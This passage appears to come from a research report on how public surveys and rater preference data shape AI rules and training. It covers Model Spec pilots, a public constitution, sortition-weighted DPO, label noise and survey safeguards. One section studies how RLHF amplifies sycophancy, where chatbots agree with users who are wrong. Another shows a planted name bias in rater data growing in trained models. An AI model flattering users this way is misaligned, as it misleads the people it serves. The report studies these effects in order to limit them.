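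The validation study shows that the criteria contain information about preferences, but it can't show that each criterion should be included, because a few bad ones would have little effect on an average across 140 prompts.

### From survey to Model Spec at OpenAI

OpenAI's route from public opinion to written rules has more steps. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In the study published that August, participants ranked replies, explained their choices, and rated and wrote criteria for individual prompts. They did not review the Spec itself, so OpenAI had to work out what general rules their answers implied.

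OpenAI first looked for disagreements between participants' rankings and those of its Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that applied the Spec. The two agreed about 80% of the time, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Some of the 20% disagreement must be noise. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs of replies, a participant who ranked at random would disagree with the Spec half the time. With 7% of participants answering this way, random answers would account for 3.5 of the 20 percentage points. Random answers don't consistently favor any position, so they shouldn't create a false pattern across many prompts, but they could easily create one within a single prompt that only about 17 people judged.

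The Model Spec Ranker can also be wrong about what the Spec requires. OpenAI notes that the model had been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. If so, it may have interpreted vague passages in the way people tend to like, and the 80% figure would overstate how well the written rules match public opinion.

OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed edits. In the automated version, a reasoning model studied the rankings and participants' explanations, suggested changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the Ranker's order closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model judged whether participants' explanations supported or contradicted those changes.

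The automated version is more vulnerable to chance, because a model that tries many edits will find some that improve agreement only by fitting random features of the data. The usual safeguard is to test the edits on answers the model has not seen, but OpenAI does not describe doing this.

OpenAI ran the automated process both on large batches of conversations and on one conversation at a time. A pattern in a large batch is less likely to be due to chance. The two approaches produced similar proposals, which is mildly reassuring, but both relied on a reasoning model and the same Ranker, so they could have made the same mistakes.

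The researcher noticed things that the automated process missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But reading everything by hand becomes impractical as the number of participants grows, and it gives one person's interpretation a lot of influence.

Finally, OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals against safety policy and product changes already under way, and the research team revised them by hand. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants widely shared and was less willing to change rules with more authority in the Spec. Employees who knew each rule's intended meaning could correct the Ranker's misreadings at this stage, but they could not check the hundreds of thousands of rankings behind the proposals.

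These filters make it unlikely that a few bogus respondents could add a rule to the Model Spec. Their answers would have to form a pattern large enough for a model or researcher to notice, and reviewers who had other reasons to be cautious would then have to accept it. Anthropic's experiment had no comparable filter after moderators had approved a statement, because the statement's place in the constitution depended on its score.

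However, OpenAI's filters also block sincere preferences, and they can't recover preferences the survey missed. If older people or people who don't read English wanted a change that the participants did not, the data would show no disagreement and nobody would propose an edit for reviewers to consider. Bad answers that happened to match the Spec would have the same effect, because the model and the researcher concentrated on the largest disagreements.

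## How much of the error survives in the trained model?

How much of the error survives depends mostly on whether the errors lean in the same direction. Random errors weaken what a model learns but rarely reverse it. A bias that participants share can survive training, and training can turn a modest preference in the data into something the model does almost every time. One wrong principle in a long constitution probably matters less, although the evidence for this comes from a single experiment.

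### Two constitutions, two similar models

Huang and colleagues trained two models for Anthropic's 2023 project that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public constitution and the other used Anthropic's own, which they call the Standard constitution. The two constitutions share roughly half their concepts.

On most tests the models were nearly identical.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
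|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores summarise which model human raters preferred in head-to-head conversations. A 22-point gap means raters would pick the Standard model as more harmless about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant.

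The models differed most clearly in social bias. The BBQ test uses questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, such as which of two people did something wrong, to check whether a model falls back on a stereotype. The Public model was less biased than the Standard model on all nine dimensions, including age, religion and race. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, perhaps because the public constitution has a principle about disabled people, while the Standard one doesn't focus specifically on accessibility.

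The constitutions had little effect on the models' political leanings. Both models' answers to opinion survey questions were closer to those of liberal Americans than conservative ones. But the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 points less representative of every political group than the other model's, even though it was trained on the public's principles. Huang and colleagues think it refused to give opinions more often because the public had asked for impartiality, which would have made its answers less representative.

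None of these tests measured whether either model followed its constitution. The closest evidence is a set of example conversations. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why scientists believe it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. Two of the researchers designed these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples show that the models could differ but not how often they did.

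### What one wrong principle could do

Replacing about half the concepts in the constitution changed political representativeness by 2 to 3 points. If the roughly 37 replaced principles contributed equally, each would account for less than a tenth of a point. On that assumption, a principle that passed the cutoff through chance or a few careless votes would have almost no visible effect on a broad test.

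Constitutional training also limits the damage from a wrong principle. The grader model applies one principle at a time, so if training uses all 75 equally often, each wrong principle affects about 1.3% of the comparisons. On many prompts, the grader will choose the better response when it applies the other principles, and those choices will outweigh the wrong ones.

The principles are unlikely to affect the model equally. The requests for impartiality may explain most of the change in political answers, and the disability principle may explain much of the improvement on BBQ's disability questions. A wrong principle would do the most harm on a subject that no other principle covers, and a general test would probably miss the harm.

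The experiment may also understate how much a constitution can affect a model. Both models learned helpfulness from the same human feedback and trained on the same harmful prompts, which the team had not chosen with the public's principles in mind. Huang and colleagues suggest that tailored prompts might have worked better. They also trained only one model on each constitution, so their results don't show how much two models trained on the same constitution would differ by chance.

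### Training on a more representative panel

Participants influence a model more directly through preference data, because engineers train it on their individual choices. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested whether a more representative group of raters would produce a better model. They trained copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on different versions of the PRISM data using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to people's choices without a separate reward model.

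One copy was trained on answers from everyone in PRISM, another on PRISM's US-balanced subset, and a third on 145 people chosen by lottery. Software first searched for groups of 145 who matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. It then set the odds of drawing each group so that the person least likely to be picked had as good a chance as possible. The fourth copy was trained on everyone's answers, with each person weighted by their chance of being drawn.

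The researchers measured success against Anthropic's public constitution. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 principles and ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

| Training data | People | Pairs of replies | Approximate passes through the data | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 1 |
| US-balanced subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2 |
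| Everyone, reweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 4 |

The panel model beat the unweighted model in 61.8% of comparisons (margin of error 1.6 points), and the reweighted model beat it in 52.0% (margin of error 1.4 points). The models ranked in the same order when Sana and colleagues repeated the experiment with two smaller Llama models.

### Why the panel model may have won

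Sana and colleagues attribute these gains to better representation. Their own mathematics gives a reason to doubt that explanation for the panel. They prove that the reweighted training objective equals the average objective across all the panels that the lottery could have drawn:

average panel objective = (1/145) × sum over everyone of (chance of being drawn × that person's average loss)

"Loss" here measures how badly the model fits a person's choices. Both methods therefore represent the US population equally well on average, and the reweighted model has ten times as much data as the panel model. Yet the panel model's lead over the unweighted model was six times as large as the reweighted model's. If representation were the main cause, the panel and reweighted models should have performed about equally well.

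The size of the training sets could explain the ranking, which runs from the smallest set to the largest. Every model trained for 3,538 steps, so training used each pair about 20 times for the panel model but only twice for the models trained on everyone. The smaller sets also changed the models more. When Sana and colleagues retrained the panel and US-subset models for fewer steps to match the size of the change, the ranking stayed the same, with slightly smaller gaps. This makes it less likely that the panel model ranked first just because it changed more, but its training still used each pair about 12 times. Sana and colleagues don't report a comparison with a model trained on 145 people picked at random.

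Repetition could matter because the researchers started from a version of Llama that had not been trained for conversation. Some of the public principles are only instructions to choose the response with "the most good qualities", so a model with more practice at answering like a chatbot might win regardless of whose values it learned.

The panel also represented the US less well than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members belonged to PRISM's US study, and 27 came from the UK study. A British Protestant with a degree could fill a place meant for an American one. The researchers drew only one panel, and the margins of error don't account for variation between panels. A different 145 people might have produced a model that won 55% or 65% of the time.

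The 52.0% result is easier to interpret because both models used the same pairs, but the reweighting both gave equal influence to each person instead of each pair and applied demographic weights. Either change could have produced the two-point gain. Training another model with equal influence per person and no demographic weights would separate their effects.

The judge, GPT-5.2, could also explain a gain this small. It preferred the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time. Sana and colleagues rightly say that this preference is too mild to explain the whole ranking, but it could account for a two-point lead if the reweighted model tended to write longer answers. GPT-5.2's rankings were largely consistent when repeated, but that doesn't show that people would agree with them.

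Finally, the public constitution used as the benchmark came from an opt-in sample, as the data did, although Sana and colleagues describe it as the product of a representative panel. If both samples lean the same way, sharing that lean will raise the score.

The study therefore offers weak evidence that demographic weighting helps a little. This fits with how little such weighting improved ordinary surveys.

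### Models trained on different groups

Training models on ratings from different groups and comparing them shows more directly how much a skewed sample matters. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot replies on subjects related to gender. The researchers then trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group.

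Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. In each case, the group that gave harsher ratings produced the model that scored better. An OpenAI model did the scoring, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

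These gaps are between samples that each contain only one group. If the effect grows in proportion to the imbalance, a sample with 20 percentage points too many liberals and 20 too few conservatives would shift emotional awareness by about one point. By comparison, training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 24 points relative to the untrained model.

The way the researchers combined conflicting ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used.

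| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Reduction in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings | 22.9 |
| Take the majority rating | 15.8 |
| Keep one person's rating | 14.6 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | 3.9 |

The last method did badly partly because participants disagreed on 85% of the replies, which left little data. A shortage of data can't explain the gap between averaging and majority voting, because both leave one label per reply. But a majority vote discards information about how strongly people disagreed. Removing disagreement to get cleaner data may therefore harm the model more than an unbalanced sample would.

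### Random errors in preference data

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models careless ratings as coin tosses, which pull every result towards 50%. Suppose 75% of careful raters prefer reply A and 10% of ratings are careless. Reply A's observed share is then 72.5%, and the gap between the two replies' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 1.10 to 0.97. Reply A still wins, and would even if 90% of ratings were careless, provided the developer had enough ratings. When careful raters are almost evenly split, 10% careless ratings mean a developer needs about 23% more ratings (1 / 0.9²) to be equally sure which reply people prefer.

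Most experiments swap the winner and loser in some pairs instead of choosing the winner at random. A random choice picks the "wrong" reply only half the time, so 20% careless ratings do about as much harm as 10% swapped labels. *TUR-DPO* (2026) measures how swapped labels affect ordinary DPO, using school maths problems.

| Swapped labels | Equivalent careless ratings | Win rate | Share of clean performance kept |
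|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| 10% | 20% | 56.2% | 96% |
| 20% | 40% | 47.6% | 81% |
| 30% | 60% | 42.1% | 72% |

Studies have found that about 4% to 18% of participants on opt-in panels give bad answers. If all of those answers were random, they would swap 2% to 9% of the labels, and the loss should be no worse than in the 10% row. Liu and colleagues cite noise above 20% in many preference datasets, but such figures may include sincere disagreement. The results in the table come from maths problems, which have right answers, so they are only a rough guide to training on values.

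Reward models can tolerate even more noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels random was 80% accurate on clean comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 76% with half the labels random and 72% with three-quarters random.

The steeper fall in the DPO experiment probably has to do with how DPO weights its training pairs. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently gets wrong. If u is the model's margin in favour of the reply labelled as the winner, the pair's weight is 1/(1 + e^u). A correctly labelled pair with a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.12. If someone swaps the label, the margin becomes −2 and the weight rises to 0.88. So a wrong label on an obvious pair has about seven times the weight that the right label would have.

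That also makes obvious mistakes easier to find. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a training method that corrects suspicious labels. With 30% of labels swapped, its models beat those from ordinary DPO about 70% of the time on two datasets. On clean data, the two methods were about equal. In simulations, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reversed between 27% and 85% of clear-cut errors, and its reversals were almost always correct. No method could undo errors on close calls. Questions of value are often close calls, so this kind of correction will help least where the public is divided.

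Correcting answers that look wrong can also remove minority opinions. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model labelled the data and people corrected only the labels most likely to be wrong. Models trained on the result did better than models trained entirely on human labels, with 6% to 7% of the human effort. For tasks such as summarising text, that suggests the human labels contained harmful mistakes. But in a survey of values, a label that conflicts with the general pattern may come from someone who disagrees.

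Random errors are a bigger problem when a developer trains in several rounds, each starting from the previous round's model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) found that with 30% noise, later versions of the model got noticeably worse. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) reports that when 40% of labels are swapped, sound and swapped labels overlap more, which makes them harder for software to tell apart. Both rates are well above what careless participants alone would produce on a typical panel.

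### Errors that everyone shares

As in an ordinary survey, more data can't remove an error that pushes everyone's answers the same way. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give the example of raters who come to prefer comforting replies after months of distressing work. They present this as a hypothesis, without data on whether it happens. But their reasoning applies to any shared bias. Checks for disagreement between raters won't detect it, even if the raters never influence one another.

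A bias that raters share can have a large effect on the trained model. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) signed chatbot replies with first names that suggested a woman or a man and a Black or a White person. They simulated 60 raters who judged the replies partly on quality and partly on the name. Before training, their models used each kind of name about half the time. After ordinary DPO, the models signed with women's names at least 96% of the time and with names associated with Black people about 99% of the time.

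The simulated raters were far less one-sided than the trained model. When two replies differed only in the racial association of the name, raters chose the one with the Black-associated name about 67% of the time. A third of the raters leaned the other way. Training turned this two-to-one preference into near-uniform behaviour that barely reflected the views of that third.

Ferrara and colleagues tried reweighting the raters to give more influence to whichever group the model fits worst, but this removed only 4% to 18% of the shift. Reweighting changes the balance between groups, so it can't correct a preference that most groups share. For example, it couldn't correct for a liking for chatbots shared by everyone who joins an online panel.

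Some consistent errors are harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, shifting the whole rating scale in one direction made almost no difference to the reward model, presumably because a shift that affects every label equally contains no information about which replies are better. A consistent error does damage when it favours a particular kind of reply.

### When training amplifies a preference

Preference training doesn't normally aim to copy the raters' split. It aims for high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The size of the penalty, β, controls how far the model can move. Suppose that two replies differ in a single feature, such as a warning at the end, and that a share s of raters prefers the version with the feature. In the ideal case, training changes the model's odds of including it as follows:

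new odds = old odds × (s / (1 − s))^(1/β)

If the starting model includes the warning half the time, the results are:

| Raters who prefer the feature | Model's rate, β = 1 | Model's rate, β = 0.5 | Model's rate, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With β at 1, the model matches the raters. Sana and colleagues used 0.1, at which a narrow majority becomes a strong habit.

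An ordinary amount of selection bias could therefore matter a lot on a divided question. Suppose that 47.5% of the public wants the warning but 52.5% of an opt-in panel does. With β at 0.1, a model trained on the public's answers would include it 27% of the time, and one trained on the panel's answers would include it 73% of the time. The five-point survey error would become a 46-point difference in behaviour. If the public were at 60% and the panel at 65%, both models would include the warning at least 98% of the time, so the error would hardly matter.

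The formula also shows why the kind of bad answer matters more than the number. Suppose careful raters are evenly divided over including the warning, and 9% of all answers are bad. If the bad answers are coin tosses, the trained model still includes the warning 50% of the time. If they all come from a language model that always picks the warning, the measured share in favor rises to 54.5%, and the trained model includes the warning 86% of the time.

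Even one wrong principle could have some effect this way. Suppose it decides 1.3% of comparisons on a subject where the other 74 principles are neutral. The grader will then favour the wrong kind of response 50.7% of the time. With β at 0.1, the trained model would give that kind of response about 57% of the time.

These figures describe the end point of ideal training, and real models often stop well short of it. Ferrara and colleagues also studied 227 real raters, who preferred longer replies and replies with formatting such as headings at about the same rate, roughly 73%. Training made the smaller of two models write answers 33% longer, but its use of formatting rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the margin of error. The differences between Ali's models were also modest. A broad difference in taste between two groups seems to grow less in training than a preference for one simple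 feature.

Whether training amplifies or suppresses a habit depends on which replies score higher. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the exact condition under which training increases sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. Under light training pressure, sycophancy increases if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can be enough to increase it, even if correcting replies score higher on average. Training has little sycophancy to amplify if the starting model almost never agrees with mistakes.

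Shapira and colleagues generated 128 replies to each of many prompts in which a user states something false. Half the replies agreed with the user and half corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the model more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher on average, and more truthful on the rest.

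Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies, because people like to see their own beliefs confirmed. They have not tested this. PRISM's participants rated replies in their own conversations, so if the suspicion is right, models trained on the dataset may learn to flatter users, no matter how representative the participants are.

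A developer can't find such a bias by studying the votes alone. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if all the raters favour a feature, the data look the same whether the feature makes replies better or the raters share a prejudice. Their method removed 81% to 95% of the shift caused by the planted name bias, but only after they specified which feature to treat as a bias. That decision is easy for names, but if a panel prefers cautious replies, the developer needs other evidence to tell whether the public does too.

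## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Recruiting people at random is the safeguard with the best evidence, but it is also the most expensive. Screening out bad answers costs less, but it also removes some sincere people. The cheapest safeguards are tests, run after the survey, of how much each result depends on the researchers' own choices. The AI projects have published very little of this testing.

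### Recruiting at random

In Pew Research Center's 2021 comparison, panels that recruit by post had less than half the average error of opt-in samples. The difference in price is much larger. Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast* recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour, and Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists a fee for companies of about 43% on top of that. YouGov also has an opt-in panel, and charges by the question. RAND, an American research organisation, has a panel of 13,000 adults that it describes as nationally representative, and sells places on a shared survey in which several clients each buy a few questions.

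| Survey | Price | Price per person |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 1,000 people, 10 minutes | $2,857 | $2.86 |
| YouGov, 1,000 adults, 10 questions | $5,300 | $5.30 |
| RAND, 2,000 adults, 8 questions on a shared survey | $16,000 | $8 |
| RAND, 1,000 adults, 10 minutes | $37,000 | $37 |

These prices may not cover the same work. Olson, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Survey Costs* that organisations define costs too differently for easy comparison. They add that estimating public opinion from an opt-in sample takes extra data, statistical models and people to check them. One speaker at their workshop reported large processing costs for opt-in data. The real gap may therefore be smaller than the thirteenfold difference between the first and last rows.

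A developer could instead spend the $37,000 on about 13,000 Prolific participants. That would cut the margin of error from 3.1 points to 0.9 but would not reduce the selection bias. Paying more for a better opt-in supplier may not help much either. *Maximize Power*, a comparison of three German panels at low, medium and high prices, found that quality rose less with price than people assume. It recommends choosing the cheapest respondents, but only for experiments, in which much of the bias cancels out.

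Recruiting by post without an existing panel is slower. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) reports that the fieldwork company SSRS wrote to 19,860 households and took more than four months to collect 5,511 responses. Each first letter contained two dollar bills. SSRS later sent households that hadn't replied a paper questionnaire with a $5 bill, and it gave everyone who took part another $10. By a rough calculation, the payments alone came to about $31 per completed interview, before printing, postage or staff time. More than half of the participants (55%) answered on paper or by phone. An online-only survey, like those the AI projects ran, would probably have lost many of them.

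Even so, only 30% of households responded. Panels lose more people because they can lose them at several stages. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives the figures for an August 2026 survey:

12% answered the recruitment survey × 74% of those agreed to join × 40% were still active × 92% took this survey = 3%

Selection bias can remain even when people are recruited at random. *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, a summary from the US Administration for Children and Families, points out that contacting people at random doesn't guarantee a random set of respondents. Verasight, which sells a competing panel, cites an analysis of the 2020 American National Election Study. That survey had a response rate of 36.7%, very high by current standards, but Trump supporters were still less likely to respond.

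Small changes in payment can help. Yan, Arrue and Cantor (2026), in *Evaluation of Offering an Electronic Gift Card and a Second Incentive*, invited 1,327 registered voters to the last of four surveys. Some got $5 in cash upfront, while others got $2 and then another $3 if they hadn't responded. Splitting the cash raised the response rate, reduced bias and had the lowest cost per interview. Splitting an Amazon gift card didn't have the same benefits. However, the experiment included only people who had completed the first survey, which 82% of those originally invited had not.

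### Lotteries, identity checks and hybrid samples

A civic lottery also starts with a mailing to random households. Organisers then draw a small group by lot from the people who accept, matching the population on traits such as age and education. The draw stops organisers from picking their favourites and eager volunteers from taking all the places, but it can't correct for differences between people who accept and those who ignore the letter. A group of 145, the size that Sana and colleagues drew from PRISM, would also have a margin of error of about eight percentage points on any vote. Lotteries are therefore better suited to discussing difficult trade-offs than to measuring how many people support a principle.

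Unlike opt-in panels, postal recruitment also stops fraudsters from signing themselves up. For its reference survey, Pew Research Center accepts only people at the addresses it has selected, and turns away their friends and relatives. In the August 2026 panel survey, Pew removed three people out of more than 5,000 for poor answers, while Meta removed about one in eleven from Community Alignment.

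Identity checks can give opt-in companies some of this protection. Verasight makes its members confirm a US mobile number from a paid carrier, compares their details with public records such as the voter file, and checks that they take surveys from the place where they registered. These steps should make it expensive to run many fake accounts, but the company's description includes no test of how much fraud they prevent. They may also turn away people who have no phone contract or appear in few public records, such as recent immigrants, and they don't stop verified members from pasting in answers from ChatGPT.

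A hybrid sample combines a small probability sample with a large opt-in one. The developer asks both samples a few of the same questions, then weights the opt-in sample so that its answers to those questions match the probability sample's. SSRS's *Navigating the Challenges of Opt In Samples Through Hybrid Solutions* promotes this as a compromise between accuracy and cost. In its example, 18% of the opt-in sample endorsed the claim that vaccines cause autism, compared with 12% of the probability sample. The claim that the government is hiding what it knows about the September 11 attacks was endorsed by 61% of the opt-in sample and 50% of the probability sample.

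Distrust of institutions could plausibly affect what people want from an AI company's product, so questions about it may be worth including. Eight questions on RAND's shared survey would cost $16,000. SSRS sells this service, but the method works only to the extent that the shared questions are related to opinions about AI.

### Warnings, attention checks and timing

Researchers who worry about AI-generated answers mostly rely on simple precautions. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen such answers, 31 had taken precautions beforehand. Twenty-one had warned participants not to use AI, 19 had used attention checks, and 10 had disabled copying and pasting. The survey can't show how often these precautions fail, because it put this question only to researchers who had seen AI-generated answers, which leaves out anyone whose precautions had worked completely.

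Attention checks catch inattentive people better than they catch machines, since Westwood's automated respondent passed nearly all of them. Blocking copy and paste is free, but it inconveniences people who draft or translate their answers elsewhere, and cheaters can still retype text instead of pasting it.

Timing data are also almost free to collect, and using them is fairly safe if researchers remove only impossibly fast responses. Velutharambath and colleagues discarded responses from anyone who finished their survey in under two minutes; the typical time was almost 14 minutes. Stricter limits are harder to justify. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people who took longer changed their answers somewhat more often, so a quick answer can come from someone with a settled opinion.

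### Questions with known answers

A developer can also hide questions with obvious answers among the real ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 90 people from Prolific. For each of nine prompts, participants chose the safer of two chatbot replies. Two of the nine prompts were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For half the participants, the checks looked like the other prompts but had one reply that was clearly safer. The others saw the same two prompts with an added instruction to select a particular reply.

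The researchers then compared people who passed both checks with people who failed at least one, using the seven other prompts.

| Type of check | Accuracy, passed | Accuracy, failed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden question with a known answer | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 |

The hidden questions seem to separate careful people from careless ones slightly better. But with 45 people per version and only seven scored prompts each, the four-point difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance. Everyone was offered the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether it made anyone more careful.

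A conscientious person could fail one of the explicit checks by following the main instructions, a flaw that designers of value surveys should avoid. The task was to choose the safer reply to a prompt about how to use social media to make a former partner feel bad, but the check's added instruction was to select the reply that explained how to do it.

In a survey about values, hidden checks can also fail people for what they believe, which is a more serious problem. To find prompts with an obvious answer, the researchers picked those where a reward model's prediction of which reply people would prefer was most confident. The "right" answer is the one that earlier raters would have been expected to give. In a survey about safety rules, someone could fail because they believe that adults should get frank answers to dangerous questions, and the developer would then delete the kind of disagreement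 it was trying to measure.

Meta's attention tests avoided this, because anyone who asked for a school essay would prefer it to a recipe, whatever their values. But the tests are so easy that they catch only people who aren't reading at all, and a language model would pass them.

Reversing the wording is another way to find people who agree with everything, and it needs no right answer. Half of the participants see "The AI should give its opinion on moral questions" and the other half see "The AI should not give its opinion on moral questions." Suppose that 80% of sincere people agree with the first version, 20% agree with the second, and 7% of participants agree with anything:

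first version: 0.93 × 80% + 7% = 81.4%

second version: 0.93 × 20% + 7% = 25.6%

The two results add up to 107%, and the extra 7 points are the share who agree with anything. This measures the problem without flagging any individual respondent, but only half the sample answers each version. It also assumes that sincere people treat the two sentences as exact opposites, and such pairs are harder to write for complicated principles.

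### Repeating a question

Repeated questions also don't require a right answer. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare them with the usual method, in which an expert reviews a sample of each person's work. Experts have their own values, so a person who disagrees with the expert may not have made a mistake. On three of the four datasets tested, an expert would have to review roughly 100 to 500 answers per person to judge reliably how careful that person is, even under ideal conditions. The researchers note that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the original work instead.

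For repeated questions with two options, they use this formula:

chance of giving the same answer twice = 1/2 + c × (1 − d) / 2

Here c is the share of questions a person answers carefully, and d is the chance that even a careful person is so unsure that they effectively toss a coin. If d is 0.1, someone who is always careful will repeat their answer 95% of the time, and someone who is careful on 80% of questions will repeat it 86% of the time.

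Ten repeated questions can't separate these two people, because both will usually match on eight or more. About 100 repeats would usually be enough, which is practical for professional annotators who label thousands of replies, but the participants in OpenAI's study saw only 5 to 20 prompts each. In a survey that short, repeated questions can help estimate how consistent the whole sample is, but they are a poor basis for deciding whom to exclude.

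Repeating questions can also make ambivalent people look careless. On the hardest kidney decisions, attentive people departed from their usual choice about 20% of the time. Someone who does this will answer the same question differently 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) and give matching answers 68% of the time. By the formula, with d at 0.1, they will appear to be careful on only 40% of questions.

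### Paying for careful work

Liu and colleagues also compare two ways to link pay to the results of such checks. A company can pay a fixed bonus to everyone above a pass mark, or raise pay gradually with each person's score. They prove that gradual pay works better when the company checks many answers. Under either scheme, the company does less well than it would if it could observe people's effort directly. Checking four times as many answers cuts this shortfall to about a quarter with gradual pay, but only to slightly less than half with a pass mark. People who know the pass mark can do just enough to clear it.

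The proof assumes that annotators weigh money against effort in a predictable way, and it doesn't measure how real people respond. In a value survey, the choice of what to reward matters at least as much as the form of payment. Paying people for agreeing with others encourages them to guess the popular answer, and paying for consistency encourages them to remember their first answer instead of reconsidering it. It is probably safer to pay a decent flat rate and offer a bonus only for attention checks unrelated to values.

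### Who gets wrongly excluded

In the golden-question experiment, people who failed a hidden check still chose the expected reply on 81% of the other prompts. If careful answers are right 92.2% of the time and careless ones are right half the time, about three-quarters of these people's answers were careful, so removing these people would have discarded mostly good data.

False alarms do the most damage in clean samples. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found that 2.4% of people failed at least one AI detection test when they took the survey in person. If this rate also applies online and the tests catch every AI-generated response, removing everyone who fails would have these effects:

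| | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated responses per 1,000 | 40 | 400 |
| Sincere people flagged per 1,000 | 23 | 14 |
| Sincere people as a share of those flagged | 37% | 3% |

Failing the same test is therefore a sensible reason to exclude someone on MTurk but a doubtful one on Prolific, where more than a third of the people it flags would be sincere. Requiring two independent failures would flag fewer sincere people but let more bad answers through.

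These figures don't show which sincere people the tests exclude. They may include participants with weak English, older people who struggle with the software and people who use AI to help them express a real opinion, but the AI projects haven't published a breakdown that would confirm this. Researchers can at least compare the age, education and first language of the people they remove with those of the people they keep. They can also label suspicious answers instead of deleting them, as 27% of the researchers who had seen AI-generated answers did in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey. They can then run the analysis with and without those answers.

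### Testing whether each principle is stable

Researchers should choose their exclusion rules before they see the results. In Mercer's 2024 survey, three reasonable ways of removing bogus respondents gave Harris leads of three to seven points. A developer with similar freedom could, without meaning to cheat, settle on the rule that gives the most convenient list of principles. Publishing the rule in advance takes almost no time or money. If an unexpected kind of fraud appears later, researchers can add a new rule and report the results with and without it.

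They can then recalculate each principle's support under several sets of weights and several contamination rates. In the following invented example, the developer will adopt a principle if at least 60% of the public supports it, and each result has a margin of error of about four points. The last two reruns take the result with full weights and use the mixture formula to correct it for bad answers, assuming 70% of those answers are "agree".

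| | Admit uncertainty | Refuse to diagnose illnesses | Keep political opinions private | Flatter sad users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 88% | 66% | 58% | 24% |
| Demographic weights | 87% | 64% | 61% | 23% |
| Full weights, adding politics and AI use | 85% | 61% | 67% | 22% |
| Full weights, 5% bad answers | 86% | 61% | 67% | 19% |
| Full weights, 15% bad answers | 88% | 59% | 66% | 14% |
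| Full range, with margin of error | 81–92% | 55–70% | 54–71% | 10–28% |
| Verdict | Secure | Borderline | Borderline | Unsupported |

A principle is secure if its whole range is above the cutoff, unsupported if its whole range is below, and borderline otherwise. Using the unweighted results alone, the developer would have adopted the rule about diagnosis and rejected the one about political opinions, but the table shows that the survey can't settle either question. Support for admitting uncertainty would stay above 60%, and support for flattery below it, even if selection bias the weights missed added another 17 points of error, as much as in Facebook's vaccine survey.

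The reruns need only a few hours of an analyst's time if the developer kept each person's answers and collected the traits needed for weighting. The main drawback is that many principles may be borderline. In Anthropic's project, a large part of the list probably would have been, because the median statement scored just below the cutoff. The developer could leave those principles out, give them less influence in training, or spend more money measuring them.

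### Limiting the power of small clusters

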